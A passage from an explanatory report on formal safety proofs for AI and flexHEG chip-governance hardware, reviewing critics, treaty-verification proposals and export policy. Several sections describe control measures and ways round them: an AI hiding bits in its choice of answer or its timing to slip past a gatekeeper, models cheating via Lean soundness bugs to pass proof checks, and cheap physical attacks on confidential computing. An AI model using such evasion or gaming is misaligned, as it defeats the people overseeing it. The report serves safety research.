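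Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside the threat model of these products. That is reasonable for their main customers, because a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider mostly worries about hackers and other tenants, and the provider's guards keep strangers away from the machines. The threat model doesn't suit the proposals to restrict AI chips, because there the suspected attacker is the owner of the data centre, who has all the access the researchers needed and can easily afford $1,000 per server.

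The attacks weaken the case for cheaper approaches that rely on protections already in the server, but they do not refute the flexHEG design, which puts the chip's memory inside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne had thought the existing protections were probably good enough for domestic regulation, but a company could hide an attack using $50 of equipment more easily than the major attack they had in mind. A registry would help, because a company could use a stolen key to impersonate only one chip, and inspectors would notice if that chip appeared to have done the work of a thousand.

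### The missing experiment

None of these projects ran an AI accelerator that checks a proof before it starts a job. A modest version looks possible with existing parts. A certified card or a small server could check proofs that a training program stays within a set number of operations. Claude or a similar model could write the proofs. The card or server would sign each program that passed, and the GPU's firmware would run only signed programs.

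The experiment would measure what the design studies can only estimate, such as how often developers would need a new proof and how long each check would take. Nvidia or another chip maker would have to sign the firmware. Testing whether the GPU resists tampering by its owner would also require putting it in an enclosure and paying a capable team to try to break in.

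## Critics of safety proofs and the replies to them

Much of the criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper and of the 2024 framework appeared in forum threads, blog posts and a short talk. These arguments show which premises informed people dispute, but not how many experts hold each view, because only people who cared enough to comment took part.

### Readers in autumn 2023

The first reports were favorable or neutral and included little scrutiny of the work's claims. The Decoder summarized the work neutrally in *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof*. The blogger Stephen Downes called it "quite a good paper" and liked its advice to start with well-specified problems such as cybersecurity.

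In October 2023, Peter McCluskey wrote on the blog Bayesian Investor that the plan had about a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the whole world required it, but he found it hard to see how the world would agree to that. His main worry was that the hardware would block the training of the unproven networks the plan depends on. He suggested requiring a proof that the training run is sealed off, but then if the safety proof failed, developers could not experiment with the network to find out why. McCluskey guessed that requiring proofs for advanced GPUs would pause AI progress for 1 to 10 years, and did not know whether successful proofs or failed enforcement would end the pause.

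Aside from the logical problems with the argument from Gödel, McCluskey had a simpler reason to doubt that a missing proof signals danger. People will rarely write a rule that matches their needs exactly, so a program without a proof may be harmless if the rule is too strict, and a program with one may be dangerous if the rule is too lax.

Readers on the forum LessWrong mostly asked how anyone would write the rules. One gave the example of proving that a network recognises dogs. The specification would be a function that takes an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 3 million colour values, and returns the true probability that it shows a dog. Nobody can write this function. The closest substitute is another trained network, so the proof would only show that the two networks agree. Safety rules would also involve ideas far more complex than "dog", such as "helping a terrorist".

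Omohundro replied that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that many such rules are simple and reusable. Every program could carry proofs that it never writes outside its memory, leaks private data or loops forever. The first rules for dangerous equipment would be machine-checkable versions of rules that people already follow, such as the US government's rules for biohazard laboratories. Omohundro accepted that choosing the rules was "not at all trivial" and wanted this work to be one of humanity's main activities for the next decade.

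Another reader asked who would translate the rules into formal language. If an AI does it, that AI has to be trustworthy, and the safety problem has only moved to that AI. Omohundro answered that a proof checker removes the need to trust any AI. This is right about an AI that writes the program and the proof, but not about one that writes the specification. The 2023 paper leaves writing the specification under human control, which works only as long as people can read the specification.

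### Dickson on symbols and the world

The most detailed critique is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024). Dickson mainly argues that a proof is about a system of symbols, whereas people want to be safe from physical events.

Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that software bugs would not make the lander fail. The result did not cover a short circuit, a faulty transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

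Dickson also argues that somebody would already be selling safety proofs if they were remotely practical. A proof that a drone cannot crash, for example, would be worth a great deal of money even in a world without dangerous AI. Self-driving cars have attracted heavy investment and endanger lives every day, but they come with no such proof.

Dickson thinks that predicting what an unfamiliar virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation as the 2022 simulation, even if human cells were as simple as that one. The simulation would also need a starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced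 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson thinks misinformation is an even harder problem. A chatbot's makers can't know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, so they don't know whose mind to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead out of context.

Dickson did not expect AI to remove these obstacles in time. He accepted that AI would help find proofs, but said the hard part comes earlier, in producing the models and specifications. Human experts have spent millions of hours on physics and biology without producing such models. An AI that only matched a human expert would add more hours of the same kind, and waiting for a superintelligence would be too late.

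The machine-checked proofs of 2026 do not refute Dickson's argument, since Dickson had conceded what they demonstrate. They do weaken the assumption that extra expert-level labour changes little, because dozens of AI agents formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. But mathematicians had already written that proof, whereas a model of the human body depends on measurements nobody has made.

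Some readers thought Dickson had attacked claims the framework does not make. Dickson wrote that its supporters mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that a safety specification may itself contain a probability of harm. He is right about the framework, whose definition allows a limit on risk, but Dickson's description better fits the 2023 paper, which refers to physically impossible breaches. Another commenter objected that nobody had proposed to simulate whole bodies, and that the framework's example was a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain known pathogens.

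### Bounds instead of simulations

In early 2025, Nora Ammann answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argued that the approach deserved serious investment and that no critic had shown otherwise, but did not claim that it would succeed or solve all of AI risk.

Ammann replied to the objection about world models that a model has to be true but need not be exact. For example, a model might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature. Engineers can establish that limit without complete data about the starting state, and they can rely on it without knowing the actual temperature. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot.

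Ammann applied this to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each pair of a protein the virus makes and a protein on the surface of human cells, and find none that lets the virus in. Each check would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is far less work than simulating a body, but Ammann admits it is still beyond current abilities. It also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had mentioned a second, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

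Omohundro gave a more modest answer to the same problem in a comment on Ammann's post. He wrote that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and the synthesiser would refuse all others. He and Tegmark had never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. Because the board makes that judgement, the proof shows only that the synthesiser follows the board's list.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the other critic whom Ammann answered at length, was not persuaded. He attended the workshop where the framework was drafted and turned down an offer to be a co-author. He called it "risible" to claim that sound models could be tight enough to be useful. For example, a wind model that allows for a hurricane at any moment is sound, but no drone could ever get permission to fly under it. Ammann's best practical example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which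 represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beat most people, but the example does not settle the dispute because, as Ammann notes, nobody has a certified limit on how far the simulation can be wrong.

Ammann also defends the framework by pointing to its monitor and backup controller. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring an excellent idea but asked why anyone with a guarantee would need it. It is needed because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. His remark is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", which suggests something less conditional.

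A backup can also make the proof easier. In a design called black-box simplex, the verifier checks before each move only that the backup could still rescue the system afterwards, so the main controller doesn't have to be proved safe. A neural network could fly the delivery drone close to a no-fly zone as long as the simple backup still had room to turn away. Each proof then covers a few seconds of flight. This answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would hold only for short periods, at least for systems that can return to a safe state, which is not possible once a pathogen design has been published.

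### Neural networks and the code they write

Hatfield-Dodds, who has practical experience with verification, maintains Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that tests software by generating random inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that he likes formal methods and wants them used alongside other approaches, but that many papers overstate what these methods can do.

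He argued first that nobody can usefully reason about the weights of a large model. Even a small one has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the problem, but the conclusions would not apply to the real network.

The two sides hardly disagree on this point. Ammann largely accepted it and said that the framework seeks guarantees about outcomes in a world model, not about the inside of a large network. Omohundro accepted it for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and pointed to gatekeepers that check a network's proposed actions. Quinn Dougherty, who edits a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, called proofs about the trained network itself a "nonstarter" in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025). He read the 2024 proofs by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues,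 which covered tiny transformers on a toy problem, as roughly a negative result. The computation they required grew almost as the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much.

The alternative is to let networks write ordinary code and prove properties of that code. Hatfield-Dodds supports this but gives two reasons why it can't replace work on the networks themselves. First, software that people can read will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some networks will stay in use and someone will have to deal with their risks. Second, a user can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks the tool which action would be best, sends the answer to a robot and repeats.

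Omohundro agreed that the conversion is easy but drew the opposite lesson, that society must restrict access to dangerous equipment because it cannot control every AI. Competition is a harder problem for his plan. In a comment on his August 2024 post with Goldhaber, Omohundro had written that an AI unable to prove its plan safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". One commenter replied that if this applied to every potentially dangerous use, the systems would almost certainly be too uncompetitive to survive. A critic of Ammann's reply asked what share of economically valuable work could meet such a standard. Ammann names suitable fields, including electricity grids, supply chains and research management, but gives no figure.

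Ammann, who defends the approach, also says it is unsuited to natural language, which is so open that specifying safe behaviour for a chatbot "seems intractable". By this account, the approach does not cover the general assistant in the earlier comparison, which was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Hatfield-Dodds found this frustrating. He wrote that supporters talk about closed, well-understood fields when discussing whether guarantees are feasible, but about the most advanced AI when discussing why guarantees matter.

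A gatekeeper must also guard against an AI that hides information in a correct answer. If 1,024 routes are equally good, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of hidden information. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If several answers must be allowed, the gatekeeper could at least limit how much information the choice can carry. A commenter noted that the time or energy an AI uses to answer could also carry a message.

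### The bet on a lock

Hatfield-Dodds also called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He had already offered a bet on one possible demonstration, the provably unpickable mechanical lock from Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects. Omohundro declined, saying he had argued that such projects should happen, not that they would. Ben Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

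If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks by the end of 2026, or if no expert seriously tries to pick one in the following year, each man gives half his stake to charity. A LessWrong moderator settles disputes. At these stakes, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is 1 in 11, or about 9%. His later estimate of below 10% therefore left the bet close to fair at best.

In April 2026, the engineering channel Works By Design released a padlock billed as unpickable. Vedhathiri (2026), in *The Unpickable Lock*, describes how its whole mechanism moves behind a barrier when the key turns, out of reach of any tool. Omohundro had recommended the same principle in 2024, separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it. The channel sent copies to lockpickers, and Techymagthings' *Defeating the [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covers an attempt by one of them.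 The bet requires a formally verified design, which this lock does not appear to have. The deadline is the end of December, so Goldhaber will probably lose.

The broader charge is that the framework is vaporware. One reader thought this unfair in early 2025, when the framework was less than a year old and ARIA was paying for projects to test it. The evidence since then is mixed. AI has produced large machine-checked proofs about real software, but ARIA has dropped the next round of the gatekeeper applications that were supposed to show guarantees working in the physical world.

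### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson's last objection bears most directly on chips. A buyer who receives a DNA synthesiser and a valid proof that such a machine cannot make anything harmful still doesn't know whether this machine matches the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and checking would mean taking it apart and comparing it with confidential design documents. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. Dickson concluded that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

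Ammann replied that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, and that hardware such as flexHEG could make the connection reliable. But a flexHEG chip is also a physical machine, so its buyer faces the same question Dickson raised, whether the device matches its published design. Its designers rely on random checks of newly made devices, tamper-proof casings and, in the 2025 version, occasional inspections of data centres. Dickson was therefore right that inspectors would be needed, though the designers hope that occasional visits will be enough. The 2025 attacks on confidential computing also support his caution, because researchers used a stolen key to make an unprotected server look genuine.

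### Narrower claims in 2025 and 2026

By October 2025 Dougherty had abandoned much of the position that critics attacked. He says a proof closes the gap between a program and its specification, but not the gap between the specification and the world. He therefore treats verified software as one layer of defence among several, and says that earlier position papers caused problems by suggesting otherwise. He wants to use verified software mainly to harden power grids and widely used security software. He reports that Omohundro would still rather try to close the second gap than fully embrace layered defence.

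Others now see the difficulty in the same place. In the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. In *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a supporter of formal methods is content for people to judge whether the question is the right one and for machines to check the long proof.

In a post on the blog Rational Reciprocity, written as a conversation with Google's Gemini, a sympathetic blogger who signs as JM raised two objections to safety proofs, that nobody can predict the consequences of an AI's actions exactly and that nobody can define safety. JM dropped the first, reasoning that rough predictions are enough if the AI keeps well away from anything unsafe. JM kept the second because an AI would have to let people make their own mistakes while preventing horrible ones, and JM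 doubts that anyone can specify that. JM still considers proofs the best hope available.

A newer objection concerns the proof checker, which most earlier critics had trusted. Reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat to get a high score. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, one of two colleagues predicts that models will learn to exploit soundness bugs in Lean, errors that let someone prove a false statement, and that their fake proofs will pass a quick check by an expert. The other colleague agrees about the danger but thinks Lean is harder to exploit. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, but it is unclear whether people deliberately searched for all of them or a model found some while cheating.

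### Which objections reach a narrow rule

The objections have very different force against a limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run and against a rule such as "do no harm":

| Target of the objection | Limit of 10²⁶ operations | "Do no harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Minor: people must settle which operations count towards which model | Severe: nobody has a formal definition of harm |
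| Modelling the physical world | Moderate: the model must cover the chip, its casing and its links to other chips | Severe: the model must cover everyone the AI could affect |
| Proving things about neural networks | Minor: the count depends on the network's size and the number of rounds, not on what it learns | Severe, unless a gatekeeper or ordinary code takes the network's place |
| Covering all hardware | Severe: a developer can train on unprotected chips | Severe: anyone can run a copied model on unprotected chips |
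| Trusting the checker | Severe: one bug could admit a forbidden program | Severe, for the same reason |

Ammann herself gives a limit on training operations as an example of something rivals could verify without trusting each other, and perhaps without revealing anything else about the training run. Dickson's points about cells and brains are irrelevant to such a limit, but his question about matching the proof to the machine still applies.

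Coverage drew less attention in these debates than specifications did, although it affects both kinds of rule equally. One commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post estimated that rebuilding the world's infrastructure would take at least 5 to 10 years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI helping. The commenter expected the delay to come from replacing physical equipment and changing people's habits, which faster proofs would not speed up. Omohundro agreed that the human response was the great unknown, and suspected that big changes would begin only after AI had caused disasters.

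Most of the critics' objections to "do no harm" have little force against an operation count because the count guarantees so little. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations passes the check whatever it was trained to do. Some rules guarantee more than an operation count but are easier to check than "do no harm". For example, a machine can check exactly whether a DNA sequence is on Omohundro's list of permitted sequences, and this rule also blocks a specific danger. Such a rule belongs in the synthesiser, however, because a GPU cannot detect what somebody will do with the sequence it computes.

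## How chip-policy researchers, industry and governments responded

Critics of safety proofs argued mostly about specifications. Researchers who study arms control and export rules worried instead about whether one government could rely on a chip that a rival government owned.

Three long assessments appeared between November 2024 and July 2025, and all assume that a well-funded state is trying to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) came mainly from the research organisation RAND and draws on interviews with 18 experts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) came from a centre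 at the University of Oxford.

These groups overlap with the designers of flexHEG. Aarne and Scher are co-authors of the Oxford report, and Petrie and colleagues thank Scher, Harack and Kulp for comments on their 2025 overview. These ties make the reviewers' praise somewhat weaker evidence than praise from outsiders, and perhaps make their doubts stronger evidence.

### How ready the reviewers thought it was

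Scher and Thiergart responded most favourably. They called one version of flexHEG "especially promising" because they thought engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They wanted the work to start early because nobody can rush hardware development once a crisis has begun. Two years have since passed, and neither of the two known prototypes, as first described, was secure enough to count as flexHEG.

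Baker and colleagues give flexHEG as their example of a network tap, a device that intercepts the data passing between chips and compares it with what the owner has declared. The strongest taps would have to read the traffic between individual GPUs. That traffic runs over proprietary links, some of which the manufacturer packages with the chip, so somebody would have to redesign them. A tap further out is easier to fit but captures less, and could only supplement other checks. Petrie and Aarne made the same compromise when they put their interlock on the network card. A tap is also useless if the owner encrypts the traffic and keeps the key.

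Their overall judgement is that a determined state could probably get around both taps and built-in chip features until research makes substantial progress.

Harack and colleagues called flexHEG "more speculative" than confidential computing for ensuring that model weights leave a device only in encrypted form, but they were impressed by one of its ideas, which is to leave the AI chip untrusted and surround it with simpler, trusted hardware. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and the known ways of inspecting them destroy the chip. Rivals could much more easily inspect a simple device on the chip's boundary.

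They build one of their own schemes on this idea:

1. Network hardware computes a hash of all the data entering or leaving a group of chips and sends the hashes to the other state.
2. The owner keeps the full data.
3. The owner later takes the data to a neutral data centre, which both states guard.
4. Software there confirms that the data match the hashes and checks them against the agreed rules.
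5. Only the result leaves the building.

The scheme could use mature parts, though nobody knows what it would cost at scale. Harack and colleagues thought a few years of serious effort could make it possible to verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing.

Harack and colleagues would have inspectors check the hardware at installation, and cameras and other sensors watch it afterwards. They do not rely on a self-destructing enclosure because they consider it very difficult to build one that resists a state. Their other scheme uses confidential computing, which academic groups broke with cheap physical attacks a few months after the report appeared. The cameras offer some protection, since those attacks required opening a server. The report had already noted the limits of such features against sophisticated attackers, citing *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible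 AI Development*, which Petrie co-wrote.

### Inspectors, slow cables and informants

Some alternatives need much less new technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same research starts with similarly basic questions about where the chips are, what they are doing and what the resulting AI systems can do.

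Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the speed of the cables that leave a group of chips. Suppose 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves but send only 10 megabytes per second to the outside. If they serve 10,000 users at 50 tokens per second each, and a token takes 4 bytes, the answers need 2 megabytes per second, so the service runs normally. To help train a model with 100 billion parameters, the group would regularly have to send out an update for every parameter. At 2 bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes and takes about five and a half hours to send. Training across many such groups would therefore be very slow, and inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with smaller and less frequent updates, which Scher and Thiergart count among the main difficulties for verification.

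Human inspection is hard to scale. Baker and colleagues cite a study estimating that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. Harack and colleagues would use inspectors when a site opens, after repairs, and for random or challenge visits. They worry little about secrecy, because a person walking through a data centre sees racks and cables but no model weights. Soviet and American inspectors carried out more sensitive visits under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Seals can be as simple as an adhesive full of glitter, which sets in a random pattern that is hard to copy and that an inspector can compare with an earlier photograph.

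Informants could also reveal violations, since hundreds of people typically work on a leading model. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as the hardware-free method closest to ready, but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how loyal the conspirators are. Harack and colleagues would not let a high-stakes agreement depend on informants, because the suspected state can choose the staff.

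Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification: chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But if those layers caught 94% of violations in declared data centres and only 20% in hidden ones, a cheat would build a hidden one, and a perfect flexHEG in every declared data centre would not prevent that.

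Petrie and Aarne agree that the hardware should not be relied on alone, and would support it with intelligence, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. The remaining disagreement is about what should come first. The designers rely mainly on the chip, while the reviewers would mostly begin with people and simpler devices and add the chip if it is shown to work.

International bodies have endorsed the general approach more than the specific design. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, ranks computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because outsiders cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings.

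### Surveillance and the power to switch chips off

A system that can check any large computation could also help a government spy on its citizens or cripple a competitor. Baker and colleagues warn that verification may leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to operations with thousands of chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

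Aarne and Petrie reply that flexHEG allows only deliberate verification, so owners always know what they are proving and can refuse an illegal demand. They would also exempt personal phones and computers from enforcement and, if possible, let small clusters run anything. They add that governments already have easy ways to watch people.

The right to refuse to answer depends on the law that protects it, because a government that can withhold a licence the chip needs can force an answer. Aarne and Petrie also admit that the guaranteed allowance for small clusters would be technically very challenging in early versions. Their best argument is that if governments come to see AI as being as dangerous as nuclear technology, they will monitor it somehow, and a chip that reveals one agreed fact is less intrusive than an official who reads everything.

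Sovereignty is harder to protect, because every voting rule disadvantages some states. If a large majority of states can change the rules, it could slow down a type of chip that one country mainly uses, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. If every major state has a veto, the one least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be. Smaller states might share a single vote, which would give them a say but slow down agreement.

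Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which one state finds a flaw that lets it remove the limits on all its chips, then refuses to sign the update that would fix it. That state would then be the only one without limits. Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility of this might stop important states from joining an agreement with enforced rules. This is one of the better reasons to use the chips only for verification.

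### When breaking the agreement pays

A common objection to any AI treaty is that somebody will break it to win the race. Aarne and Petrie answer with the two-bloc model mentioned earlier, in which the treaty holds as long as

U × (1 − p) × q < 1

The 1 on the right is the value of keeping the treaty and the present balance of power. On the same scale, U is the value of winning the race, and losing and catastrophe both have a value of 0. The chance that an open race ends in catastrophe for both sides is p, and the chance that the first bloc to break the treaty goes on to win is q.

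The left side is what a bloc can expect from breaking the treaty. It gets smaller as the value of winning (U) and the chance of winning (q) fall, and as the chance of catastrophe (p) rises, so the treaty needs upper limits on U and q and a lower limit on p. Aarne and Petrie's main text mistakenly gives the value of winning as at least 1.5, instead of at most 1.5 as in their appendix.

| Value of winning (U) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | First defector's chance of winning (q) | Expected value of breaking the treaty | Does the treaty hold? |
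|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 60% | 0.81 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 10% | 75% | 1.01 | Just fails |
| 2 | 10% | 60% | 1.08 | No |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 0.80 | Yes |

The second row uses the limits in the main text, and breaking the treaty comes out slightly better than keeping it. The appendix gives the exact limit on the chance of winning as 74%. The appendix also has an error in the other direction, where Aarne and Petrie write that the treaty holds whatever the chance of winning if p is greater than 1/U, or two-thirds when U is 1.5. Their own inequality requires p to be greater than 1 − 1/U, which is only one-third.

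FlexHEG affects only one of these numbers, q, which quick detection keeps near 50%. The hardware does not make victory less attractive or the race seem more dangerous to a president. Aarne and Petrie support their 10% with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or more. They reason that the risk would be higher without cooperation, but their model depends on what governments believe, which the survey did not measure.

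In the model, losing to a rival is also no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie accept that this is unrealistic and that correcting it would make cheating more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, for example, the limit on the chance of winning would fall from 74% to about 68%.

Persuading a leading state to join a treaty may be harder than keeping it in. A bloc that is already ahead and gives itself an 80% chance of winning would value the race at 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) and stay out. It might join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions that made the treaty worth more than 1.08. The model is most useful for showing which beliefs a treaty depends on, but it cannot show that anyone holds them.

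### What chipmakers have to lose

Most versions of flexHEG would need chip companies to cooperate, and the companies have several reasons not to. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. Fixing a security flaw can also delay a product. Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for a critical one, while a state might gain far more by keeping the flaw secret. If a built-in feature had a flaw that no update could repair, the owners might need new chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

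Trade secrets are another obstacle. Rivals would trust a feature inside a leading chip only if they could watch companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC design and make it. Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" from the firms and their governments unless somebody finds a way to do this without exposing how the chips are made. This is a strong argument for a separate guarantee processor, which older and less secret factories could produce.

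A US Senate bill in 2025, the Chip Security Act, would have required exported AI chips to verify their location. On 31 July that year, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any, and a few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because these features would help hackers and hostile states.

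A flexHEG that only verifies has no kill switch, and its designers want everyone to be able to inspect it. But China's objection shows that even a suspected function can alarm a customer, and a flexHEG would have a real one that its owner could not remove. Later in 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their location. That is closer to what a chipmaker will accept, though a smuggler can decline to install it.

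### An export rule that disappeared

Much of the early support for flexHEG came from a small group. ARIA and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, both funded work on the idea. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI, has also supported it. This support helped produce designs and prototypes, but only customers or governments can get such devices installed in millions of servers.

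Petrie and colleagues expected commercial demand and US export controls to drive the adoption of security features. Commercial demand for protecting models and data had already produced confidential computing. In January 2025 the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Framework, which divided the world into tiers and limited the export of advanced chips and models. From 2026, approved companies that wanted to run controlled models in middle-tier countries would have needed extensive security in their data centres. Petrie and colleagues hoped that security features would begin as good practice, become a legal requirement and finally support international agreements.

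On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the US Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Framework. It promised a replacement and, in interim guidance, warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips and against letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. Older controls on sales to China stayed in place. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan made exports of American AI a priority. It also recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips, a much smaller demand than a guarantee processor.

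### From treaties to trade

Ammann and Dalrymple adapted the argument to this climate in a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, presenting the same guarantee processor, interlock and enclosure as a way to sell more AI. An American company could export chips widely, along with models that run only on those chips, and remain confident that nobody had stolen the weights or removed the safeguards. Customers could confirm they were getting the model they had paid for.

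They compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers hesitated to pay because they could not tell how far a car had been driven. The odometer helped honest sellers by proving their claims. The comparison is fair, and it extends to the device's weakness, since dishonest sellers learned to wind odometers back.

Ammann and Dalrymple do not think the market will build the device on its own. In their view, no company has the necessary mix of skills, money and incentives, and security is a public good that firms tend to undersupply. They propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, run either like a DARPA project or by a non-profit created for the task. All the work would be open so that outsiders could test and trust it.

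The sum is tiny compared with the cost of a large data centre, but the IFP programme also has a lower target than the August 2024 memo, which called for at least level 7 on the technology readiness scale. The programme would reach level 5 or 6 after three years, meaning a prototype that works in a relevant environment, and industry would do the remaining development. Even if it had started immediately, it would have finished in 2028, after many of the data centres that the designers wanted to reach had opened.

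The new argument is more likely to persuade a government that wants exports, and it gives companies a reason to fit the device voluntarily. It also means that the first chips to get the device will be those of firms that want to reassure their customers. States planning secret training runs, which were the original reason for the design, will not fit it.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would include teams of inspectors and chips that prove the size of a training run.

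Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. It might also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. None of these measures needs a new kind of chip, because an American regulator can send inspectors into American companies and fine those that lie. It has no such power over Chinese laboratories, so extending the limits to China would bring back the problem that flexHEG was meant to solve.
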